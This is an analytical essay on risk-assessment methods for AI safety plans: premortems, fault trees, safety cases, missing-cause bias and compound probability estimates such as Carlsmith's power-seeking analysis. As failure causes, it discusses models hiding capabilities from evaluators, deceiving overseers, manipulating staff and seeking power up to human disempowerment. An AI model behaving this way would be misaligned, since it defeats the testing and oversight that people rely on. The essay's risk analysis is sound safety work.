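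Listing reasons for failure doesn't always reduce overconfidence. In 2004, two psychologists reported that students who listed reasons why they might do badly in an exam overcame both overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018) and found neither improvement. The students weren't doing a premortem, since nobody asked them to imagine that they had already failed. The failed replication is still a reason for caution about premortems, which have been tested in only a few, mostly small experiments.

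Better performance matters more than lower confidence. The best evidence that premortems improve performance is a trial described in *Premortem light* (2016), with 48 trainee army officers at Michigan Tech, an American university. Small teams attempted six unfamiliar challenges on an obstacle course, using a short premortem for half of them and their usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. The trial eventually included 52 trainees, with similar results. Each team used both methods, so the difference can't come from abler trainees happening to get the premortem.

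Experiments at the same university found a less consistent effect on the number of reasons. In one, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a method that asks about the worst case. The two methods produced different kinds of reasons and solutions, but not significantly different numbers of them. In another, 82 people considered a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. People who understand a plan well may see its weaknesses however the question is put, and imagining failure may help more with a plan they don't understand, but the experiments weren't designed to settle this.

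Organisations that use premortems tend to praise them. Miller led a group that reviewed about two dozen American military concepts and strategies between 2002 and 2007, and he reports that every premortem taught the group something new. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the premortems had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. These reports show that the exercise is practical on serious projects. They are weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives, since people who chose a method and have used it for years are likely to think well of it.

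### When planners blame the outside world

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found an unwelcome side effect of premortems. They asked 937 people to predict results in the American basketball playoffs, 708 to make predictions about fantasy football, and 615 to set themselves a health goal. In a pilot study, 85 people solved anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants imagined a bad outcome, a good outcome or an unspecified outcome, or did no exercise. Those who imagined an outcome listed at least two reasons for it. Everyone could then try to improve their result, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction.

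The premortem lowered confidence, as in other experiments. But people who did it were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. This difference was clearest in comparison with people who had imagined success, so part of it may come from how readily that group took credit for success. The researchers found no difference between the groups in what people did to improve their results.

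If an AI company's staff behave the same way, they will mostly blame rivals, governments and bad luck in a premortem on the company's safety plan. They will suggest "a Chinese company released a stronger model" before "we released ours because we needed the revenue". RAND's Army study also left out the planners' own behaviour, so a company that used both methods could still overlook its own decisions.

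A company's staff might not do this. Gandhi and her colleagues studied individuals with personal stakes, many of whom were predicting games they couldn't influence. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) covers 68 people in ten teams who did premortems early in a year-long project to build a game. Most of the reasons they gave for failure concerned their own work, such as poor execution of the design, bad communication within the team, and a game with too many levels. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it.

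Yet few of those teams simplified their games, even though they had identified complexity as one of the main dangers. They didn't want to scale back their plans. For an AI company, the equivalent of scaling back would be to delay a model or give up a source of revenue. Adding another test to the plan is much easier, so the number of remedies a company lists is weak evidence of whether it will adopt the difficult ones.

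A facilitator can make it harder for participants to overlook the company's own conduct by running the exercise on a condition about that conduct, such as Anthropic pausing when its 2024 safety policy requires it. The facilitator might say, "It is 2035, and Anthropic didn't pause when its policy required it. Why?" Participants can still answer that a rival was about to overtake the company, so the facilitator should ask what the company had done earlier that left it unable to accept losing its lead. Perhaps it had borrowed heavily or promised investors a new model every few months. The facilitator could also require everyone to write down at least one cause within the company's control before anyone reads out a list. Both remedies take little effort, but researchers haven't tested either against the bias that Gandhi and her colleagues found.

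### Language models as participants

A language model can also take part in a premortem, without the risk of offending colleagues. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with an evaluation of the same plan by a model such as GPT-4. They call this qualitative comparison a first step. It examines how similar the two sets of reasons are, but not whether the model's reasons are more often correct or lead to a better plan. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its answers are a poor guide to what current models would contribute.

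A chatbot may not mention how a plan could fail unless the user asks. *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025) reports interviews with 14 people who had used ChatGPT for long-term plans, on subjects from personal well-being to professional learning. ChatGPT had helped them divide large goals into steps and stay motivated, but its suggestions were often generic or idealised. The participants wanted it to acknowledge uncertainty and the possibility of failure. A premortem prompt at least requires the model to discuss failure, though the answer may be just as generic.

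Counting reasons, as Mitchell and her colleagues did, is almost useless for judging a model, because a model will produce a hundred on request. A fairer test would copy the torpedo experiment and check whether models find the risks that planners missed in real projects. The researchers would have to choose projects that weren't in the models' training data. Until someone does this, it is sensible for people to write their own lists first and then use the model's list to look for gaps, so that its suggestions don't shape their thinking from the start.

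An AI company has a further reason to be careful if its safety plan depends on models being honest with their overseers. The plan could fail because the models are dishonest, and a company that asks its own model to explain such a failure is relying on the honesty it wants to examine. The model's suggestions can still be useful because people can check each one, but no one should be reassured if the model doesn't mention a danger.

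### Plans that run for decades

The cadets found out within minutes whether their plans worked, and the game developers found out within a year. None of these experiments tested whether a premortem improves forecasts of what will happen in ten or thirty years. The results also may not carry over to long-term AI strategy. Klein expects participants to draw on their experience, including the "scars" of earlier failures, but nobody has seen a plan for superintelligence fail. Participants will have to draw on treaties, software projects and industrial accidents instead, and they may take the wrong lessons from them.

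Researchers could get results sooner by testing conditions that will be settled within a year or two. For example, they could ask forecasters how likely it is that embedded evaluators will publish a seriously critical report by the end of 2027, and have half the forecasters do a premortem on that condition before answering. Scoring both groups after that date would show whether the premortem makes people more accurate or only less confident. With enough such questions, the researchers could also see how often the reasons people gave for failure turned out to be the real ones.

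## Fault trees, safety cases and the problem of missing causes

A premortem lists reasons for failure, but it doesn't show which would be enough on their own and which would do harm only in combination. Engineers work this out with a fault tree, which joins the causes of a failure with AND and OR.

### A fault tree for undetected capabilities

Many AI safety plans depend on the condition that companies detect dangerous capabilities before deployment, the point at which they release a model for use. A fault tree for this condition starts with its failure, which engineers call the top event. Suppose that a company tests every new model and then lets outside evaluators test it too. A dangerous capability then goes undetected only if both miss it:

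- Top event: the company releases a model with a dangerous capability that nobody has detected. This takes both of the failures below (AND).
  - The company's tests miss the capability. Any one of these causes is enough (OR):
    - The company has no test for it.
    - The company's testers don't get the model to do its best.
    - The model recognises the tests and hides the capability.
  - The outside evaluators miss the capability. Any one of these causes is enough (OR):
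    - The evaluators have no test for it.
    - The evaluators have too little time or access.
    - The model recognises the tests and hides the capability.

Deception by the model appears twice but counts as one cause, on the assumption that a model that could fool the company could also fool the evaluators.

A cut set is a combination of causes that is sufficient for the top event. It is minimal if taking away any one cause would make it insufficient. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst pairs each cause of the company's failure with each cause of the evaluators' failure, which gives nine combinations. Deception is sufficient by itself, so the four pairs that add another cause to it aren't minimal. Five minimal cut sets remain:

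1. The model hides the capability.
2. Neither the company nor the evaluators have a test for it.
3. The company has no test for it, and the evaluators have too little time or access.
4. The company's testers don't get the model to do its best, and the evaluators have no test for the capability.
5. The company's testers don't get the model to do its best, and the evaluators have too little time or access.

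The evaluators protect the company against its own mistakes, because a capability it misses goes undetected only if they miss it too. They don't protect it against deception by the model, which is a common cause of failure for both sets of tests. Even if the company hired another team of evaluators, deception alone would still be enough to make all the tests fail, unless the model couldn't recognise the new team's work as a test.

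Cut sets can also be used after a failure to find its actual causes, as *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows. In the example, an investigator who learned that the evaluators had a good test and plenty of time could rule out every cut set except deception.

An analyst with a probability for each cause can calculate the probability of the top event. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga, 2023) gives the example of a seal that can fail in two ways. One requires two components to fail together and has a chance of one in a million. The other requires at least four to fail and has a chance of about three in a trillion, so it adds almost nothing to the total. The calculation assumes that the components fail independently, which Jimenez-Roa and colleagues warn isn't always true. They add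 that people usually build the trees by hand and rely on expert judgment to check them.

### Starting from parts or from interactions

Failure mode and effects analysis works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and traces the consequences, often scoring each failure by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect it is. An analyst going through the parts of a testing programme, including its software, its staff and the evaluators' contract, might find that the software can stop halfway through a test and record a low score. The tree above does not include this fault, so the analyst would add it to the causes of the company's failure.

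The method usually examines one part at a time, so it is poor at finding combinations of failures. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), NASA relied on this and other qualitative methods until the loss of the Challenger space shuttle in 1986, and has increasingly used fault trees since then. The handbook says the nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant.

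A system can also become unsafe while every part does its job. System-theoretic process analysis looks for such cases by examining how people and machines control one another. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe it as reasoning backwards from an undesired event to the ways controls might not have the desired effect. For example, evaluators might test a model in March and correctly report that it is harmless. If the training team keeps improving it and the company releases the April version, the public receives a model that nobody has tested, even though everyone followed instructions.

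### Safety cases and their defeaters

A safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe, whereas these methods start from failures or from parts that could fail. The case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones, explains why together they support it, and gives evidence for each. Critics then look for defeaters, stated reasons to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to a claim. In 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases.

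Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through an example over twelve weeks. RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people, wants an AI agent to write its software. Its draft safety case includes the claim "All residual risks identified". One defeater is that employees who keep using the agent may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, for instance by no longer reading its code carefully.

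A developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, or by changing the system or the claim so that the objection no longer applies. The team had assumed that overseeing an AI agent was equivalent to overseeing a human programmer. One defeater was that AI systems differ from people in how fast they work and how much they produce. The team replaced the assumption with claims about stricter controls.

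The defeater about employees is harder to deal with. The team rated it highly severe, judged that neither more evidence nor better arguments would remove it, and left it open. RobotCorp could narrow the claim to risks its methods can find. The person responsible for the decision could then accept the remaining doubt, giving reasons, or refuse to deploy the agent.

By the end, the team had resolved only one of its 18 defeaters, but it had already changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. This suggests that writing down defeaters can affect what people decide, though the company was fictional and the method's developer supported the team.

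### People barely notice missing branches

Any list of conditions or causes depends on a claim like RobotCorp's, that nothing important is missing. People are poor judges of whether a list is complete, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found in *Fault Trees*, using a tree for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also describes the experiment.

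The full tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers showed it to 93 students. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with three of the main branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

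Students who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a shorter one.

| Who judged | Branches removed | Share for "all other problems" in the full tree | Share it should have had in the shorter tree | Share it received |
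|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% among students whose tree had no starting, ignition or mischief branch.

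Expertise seems to reduce people's insensitivity to causes missing from a fault tree, but not remove it. Mechanics who saw a shortened tree moved about 41% of the omitted causes' share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree, so Slovic and colleagues are slightly unfair to call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

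One likely explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the causes shown in a fault tree come to mind more easily than those left out. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this against the possibilities that people aren't sure which branch a cause belongs to and that they trust whoever drew the tree. They concluded that ease of recall is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguous branches can make it worse.

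These students were judging cars, which most people have some experience with. Nobody has comparable experience with plans for superintelligence, so conditions missing from the list should be even harder to notice. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. An analyst comparing two strategies could make the same mistake by listing thirty conditions for one and ten for the other, then concluding that the one with ten is safer when it may only have been examined less closely.

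Omissions matter most when the calculated risk is very small. If the engineers in the seal example had overlooked a cause with a chance of one in 100,000, it would add about ten times as much risk as everything on their tree combined.

### Looking for what is missing

The simplest remedy is a catch-all branch with its own probability. The students' trees already had such a branch, but the students gave it only about a third of the share it should have had, so an intuitive estimate for unlisted causes will probably be too low. Records of comparable projects provide a better estimate. If unlisted causes caused half of all past failures, and the listed causes give a new project a 5% chance of failure, the total should be about 10%. A strategy without precedents has no such records, so its analyst can only guess, but writing down a guess, such as 10% for unlisted causes, at least lets others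 dispute it.

Another remedy is to have two teams list causes separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many causes both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. If the teams find a and b causes, with m in common, the estimated total is a × b / m. Suppose one team finds 20 causes and the other finds 15, including 10 of those 20. The second team has found half of the first team's causes, so its 15 are probably about half of all the causes, which puts the estimated total at 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so both have probably missed about five.

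This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every cause is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious causes and colleagues will share blind spots, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. A small overlap is therefore good evidence that causes are missing, provided the teams haven't described the same causes in different words, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

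Outside critics can help, although they may find that an analysis is unreliable without being able to correct it. In 1975, the American government published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of a core melt in a nuclear reactor. Three years later, an official review concluded that the study's margins of error were certainly too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. Barrett and colleagues got more specific results by comparing RobotCorp's safety case with British guidance on employees who harm their own organisations. They realised that they hadn't considered an AI agent that manipulates staff, makes a malicious employee more skilled, or gives someone else access to the company's systems. They had already brainstormed defeaters, so the guidance from another field seems to have added something that their own discussion missed.

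Past failures can also suggest what to look for. If a strategy depends on companies detecting dangerous capabilities before deployment, an analyst can turn Slovic and colleagues' examples of what experts have overlooked into questions about how that detection could fail.

| Past failure | What experts overlooked | Question about the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room could misdiagnose the reactor's problems | Could testers misread a warning sign? |
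| The pesticide DDT | It had side effects that scientists hadn't considered before its use became widespread | Is there a dangerous capability that nobody has thought to test for? |
| The DC-10 airliner | Loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems | Could the model become dangerous when users connect it to other tools? |
| Acid rain from power plants | The damage to ecosystems built up slowly | Could a capability appear only after weeks of use? |
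| Dams and levees | People felt safe and built on the flood plain, so average yearly losses rose | Will the company relax other safeguards because it trusts the tests? |

The question about tools exposes a gap in the fault tree. A company and its evaluators could test a model properly and still miss a capability that it has only when combined with software that users add later. Barrett and colleagues list a similar defeater, that tools and memory might give an agent abilities the tested model lacked.

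History is a poor guide to failures without precedent. Slovic and colleagues quote a study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they should worry about. But for familiar kinds of project, the overall failure rate is informative because it includes failures from causes that nobody listed. About one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. The engineers of the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976, were certain they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction. The overall failure rate would have given them a reason for doubt even if they couldn't think of another problem.

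### Machines and societies

Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees alone can provide deep insight into AI catastrophes, though they think variations could be very useful. Such catastrophes would involve interacting economic, political and social factors as well as failures of individual components. Their review leaves out techniques originally developed to assess hardware reliability. They advise AI companies to use several techniques together.

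Their objection applies especially to conditions that depend on how people respond to one another. Whether China joins an agreement to slow AI depends partly on what it expects the United States to do, and American policy depends on what the US government expects China to do. An ordinary fault tree can't represent this mutual dependence because it has no loops. It works better for a procedure such as testing a model, where the analyst can name the steps and the people responsible.

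But even an incomplete tree can help people find missing causes. The tree for undetected capabilities leaves out the possibility that managers tell testers to stop early because a launch date is approaching. Because the tree is written down, a critic can see that this cause is missing and where to add it. Engineers have also used fault trees for systems that nobody designed. Slovic and colleagues reproduce one for nuclear waste buried in a salt deposit, whose causes include volcanic activity, a large meteorite and accidental drilling.

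Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI developers should trace each step from a source of danger to the harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is. They would adapt fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis, and system-theoretic process analysis for this purpose. They don't think a safety case can replace the scenarios, because it doesn't aim to cover every way things could go wrong.

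Published work doesn't meet this standard. Touzet and colleagues find that most scenarios cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and don't usually follow the whole chain from danger to harm. Most public estimates measure only what a model can do. A high score on a hacking test, for instance, doesn't show who would use the model for an attack or how much damage they would do.

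Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do follow the chain to its end. In their main sequence, an AI system contributes to serious harm, the harm spreads, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and attempts to preserve or restore what matters fail too. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, since showing that AI could cause a disaster doesn't show that humanity would be unable to recover. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that sequence, but other sequences may remain. An analyst who looked only for disasters would miss another sequence they describe, in which people gradually hand over authority until they can no longer take it back.

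The Sienickis call their work a failure-mode analysis but say it isn't the standard engineering method. They don't score the failures or estimate the probability of extinction, so their analysis can show where a safety plan has no safeguard but not which gap is most dangerous. Adding probabilities would also be difficult because events in the same sequence can make one another more or less likely. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this dependence.

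## How likely it is that every condition holds

A plan that needs all its conditions to hold can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely condition is to hold. Its chance of success is usually much lower than that, and how much lower depends on whether the conditions tend to hold or fail together.

### The chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one statement given that others are true. Amodei's plan to slow AI development needs outside evaluators who have access to the companies and who publish unflattering findings. Suppose the evaluators have an 80% chance of getting access and, if they get it, a 50% chance of publishing such findings. Out of 100 possible futures, they have access in 80 and publish in half of those, so both conditions hold in 40.

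The chain rule extends this to any number of conditions. For three, it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule is exact for any set of conditions, in any order, provided that each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold. The evaluators can't publish what they find inside a company without access to it, so the 40 in 100 futures in which they publish already exclude those in which they lack access. Multiplying the 80% chance of access by that overall 40% would count the lack of access twice and give 32% instead of the correct 40%.

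Conditions are independent if learning that some of them hold doesn't change the probability of the others. If they aren't independent, an analyst can't just multiply their separate probabilities, and has to consider how likely each condition would be if the others held.

### Eight conditions at 90%

Suppose a plan has eight necessary conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9^8, or about 43%, so the plan will probably fail even though each condition is likely to hold.

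If eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding but aren't independent, the chance that all eight hold can be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each condition fails in 10. The chance is highest if all eight fail in the same 10 futures, which leaves 90 in which the plan succeeds. It is lowest if no two conditions ever fail in the same future, because the failures then cover 8 × 10 = 80 futures and the plan succeeds in only 20.

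The probability that every condition holds is at most the probability of the least likely condition. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the conditions' chances of failure, or zero if that sum is more than 1. With ten conditions at 90% each, the lower limit is zero.

The chain rule gives the same limits. If the conditions fail only together, once one of them holds, the other seven are certain. If they never fail together, each condition that holds makes the next less likely to hold, even though each has a 90% chance when considered separately. After the first condition holds, 90 of the 100 futures remain, and the second holds in 80 of them, or 89%. After seven hold, 30 futures remain, and the eighth holds in 20 of them, or 67%.

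The conditions of an AI strategy can depend on one another. A US government alarmed about AI would be more likely both to grant companies an antitrust exemption and to seek an agreement with China, so those two conditions would tend to hold together. Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A company may have to borrow heavily to stay at the frontier of AI development, and the debt would make it less willing to pause.

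### Where an improvement helps most

Now suppose that seven of the eight conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the other has only a 30% chance, and all eight are independent. The table shows how different improvements would change the chance that all eight hold.

| Improvement | Chance that all eight hold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | |
| Raise one strong condition from 90% to 100% | 15.9% | 1.6 |
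| Raise the weak condition from 30% to 40% | 19.1% | 4.8 |
| Make all seven strong conditions certain | 30.0% | 15.7 |
| Make the weak condition certain | 47.8% | 33.5 |

The gain from improving one condition is the size of the improvement times the probability that all the others hold. If seven conditions each have a 90% chance of holding and an eighth has a 30% chance, raising the weak one by ten points adds 0.1 × 0.9^7, or 4.8 points, to the plan's chance of success. Raising a strong one by ten points adds 0.1 × 0.9^6 × 0.3, or 1.6 points. Making all seven strong conditions certain would raise the plan's chance of success to only 30%, compared with 48% from making the weak one certain.

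Making the weak condition (30%) ten points more likely raises the chance that every condition holds by three times as much as doing the same for a strong one (90%), because 90% is three times 30%. An analyst should therefore work on the weak condition unless progress there takes more than three times the effort. It might, since persuading a hostile government to sign a treaty could be far harder than writing a better test. Links between conditions can also change the calculation. If the weak condition holds only in futures where the other seven also hold, making a strong one more likely doesn't raise the overall chance.

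### Conditions that have to last

Katzke calculates that a 1% yearly risk of an agreement failing becomes about 63% over a century. This applies the chain rule to years, since the agreement has to survive each year given that it survived the ones before. At a 1% yearly risk, it has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. A 90% chance of lasting the century would require a yearly risk of about 0.1%.

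If a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold for ten years, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99^80, or about 45%. This is close to the 43% for eight conditions that each have a 90% chance of holding, because a 1% yearly risk leaves about a 90% chance of lasting a decade. A planner who gives a ten-year condition a 90% chance is therefore claiming that its risk of failure is only about 1% a year.

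These calculations treat the yearly risk as known and constant, which can make the total risk look too high. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives the example of someone who knows little about the year 2093, so they guess that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in that year, as in every other. That implies a 63% chance of doom within a century. But anyone alive in 2093 will have seen humanity survive for decades, which is evidence that the yearly risk is lower than 1%.

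Uncertainty about a yearly risk can greatly change the risk over a century. Suppose a treaty's yearly risk of collapse is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, for an average of 1%. The chance that it collapses within a century is then about 47%, compared with 63% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%. If the treaty survives for fifty years, the chance that its yearly risk is 0.1% rises from 50% to about 71%, and the risk of collapse in the next year falls to about 0.6%.

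### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for an argument that breaks an event into stages, gives each one a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a misleadingly small number. Kaufman (2016) quotes his account in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work an egregious example of the fallacy. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

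Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, an American statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015, Silver described "six stages of doom" that awaited Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination, and gave Trump a 2% chance of winning it, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. Trump won the nomination. A forecaster can reach a number that low without being very pessimistic about any one stage, because a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages gives only a 1.6% chance of surviving them all.

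Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably failed to condition on the earlier stages. To judge the last stage, Silver should have imagined what he would believe about Trump after seeing him win all the others. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver used his opinion from 2015 instead.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 10% chance that Trump had an unusual hold on Republican voters, which would give him a 95% chance of surviving each of the six stages. Otherwise he was an ordinary outsider with a 45% chance at each. Averaged over both possibilities, his chance at each stage taken separately is 50%. But his chance of surviving all six is about 8%, roughly five times the result of multiplying six 50% chances, because a candidate who has survived five stages probably has the unusual hold on voters and so has about an 86% chance of surviving the last.

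People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, even where they are appropriate. For eight independent conditions to have a 90% chance of all holding, each must be 98.7% likely, and few people would feel justified in giving that figure for anything political. If they write 80% or 90% to be safe, every extra condition lowers the overall probability. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more conditions.

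The remaining error is to treat optional stages as required, which makes the estimate too low. The diner's estimate would be too low for this reason if it ignored his neighbour's car. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error affected Silver's forecast much, though he has often seen it elsewhere.

Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that Silver was wrong. But Silver admitted to "a big mistake" in May 2016, according to Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, which adds that he hadn't based his early dismissal of Trump on the numbers. He was also slow to change his mind. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him putting Trump's odds at "considerably" less than 20% about six months before he declared that Trump would win. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that Trump could be recognised as a serious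 contender by January 2016 and was close to inevitable by early February. The episode is stronger evidence against ignoring polls and updating slowly than against multiplying probabilities.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so if it gives a wrong answer, the error must be in the probabilities or the list of stages. An analyst can correct either without giving up the method.

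Carlsmith (2021) warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that using very few premises, or forecasting a conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. For example, the claim "Slowing AI development will make the world safer" requires that companies actually slow down, that researchers use the time to advance alignment, and that what they learn from present models applies to later ones. Someone who gives the claim a 70% chance may not have noticed that all three conditions must hold.

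A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar defence of his own estimate, in a review that Harms criticises. He puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He multiplies a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training doesn't align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that near misses don't lead people to shut the agents down, and 80% that the AI can then defeat humanity. He knows about the fallacy and replies that he conditioned each stage on the others. He also points out that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

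Harms objects that telling yourself a figure is conditional doesn't mean you have updated enough. His example is the 40%. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, alignment is probably very hard or the companies are careless, and careless companies are less likely to shut down a profitable system after a near miss. Harms also points to dangers outside the five stages, such as someone using an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. The blogger had separately put misuse at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment, so quoting only the 2.6% would badly understate how worried he was.

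### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. It covers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power. He divided the argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

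| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the premises above | Probability that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
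| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the figures for the individual premises unchanged.

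Carlsmith called his numbers unstable, and multiplying them makes the total even less stable. With low and high estimates for each premise, his total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. If every figure in the table were a fifth higher, with the last capped at 100%, the total would rise from 5% to about 13%, so a reader who thinks he is slightly too optimistic about every premise should more than double his total.

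Some of Carlsmith's premises also depend on the same idea, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that power helps with so many different goals that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that leading arguments for the difficulty of alignment and for harmful power-seeking both appeal to this claim. He argues that nobody has established a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. If he is right, both premises lose support together. Conversely, someone who assumes that alignment is hard should usually become more confident that deployed systems will seek power. Carlsmith allows for this, writing that harmful failures become much more likely once he assumes strong incentives and difficult alignment.

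Thorstad's criticism also shows why listing premises is useful. He can identify the steps he finds unconvincing, and readers can see how much the conclusion depends on them. Critics would have had much less to examine if Carlsmith had given only a figure of 5%.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence, thought 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's answer lies between the two, so Soares worries that it comes more from splitting the question into steps than from the evidence.

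Carlsmith had tried to guard against this in an appendix that restates the argument with three premises. He assigned a 65% probability that such systems would become possible, 35% that alignment would be much harder than building a misaligned system that looks attractive, and 20% that misaligned systems would then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he again rounded to 5%.

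Halving the number of steps in Carlsmith's argument didn't raise the total probability considerably, as it should have if the number of steps were driving his answer. But this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree. The shorter argument drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and more. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is half a percentage point lower. Carlsmith had warned that differences this small are noise.

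Soares ran the same test on himself. His quick estimates for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six premises he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, or about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the fallacy. But the format can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith, since changing it moved his answer by eight points and their estimates were 72 points apart.

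Much of the disagreement is about warning shots, meaning AI disasters serious enough to alarm people but not to end human control. Carlsmith thinks the world might get the problem under control after a disaster costing more than $1 trillion, so he gives only a 40% chance that things would then get worse until humanity loses power. Soares believes few AI systems will be capable of such a disaster without also being capable of killing everyone. He also doubts that people would learn much from one, citing their failure to ban dangerous virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of raising his figure because the disaster and the loss of power may be more closely linked than he had assumed. Doubling it to 80% would by itself raise his overall probability to about 10%.

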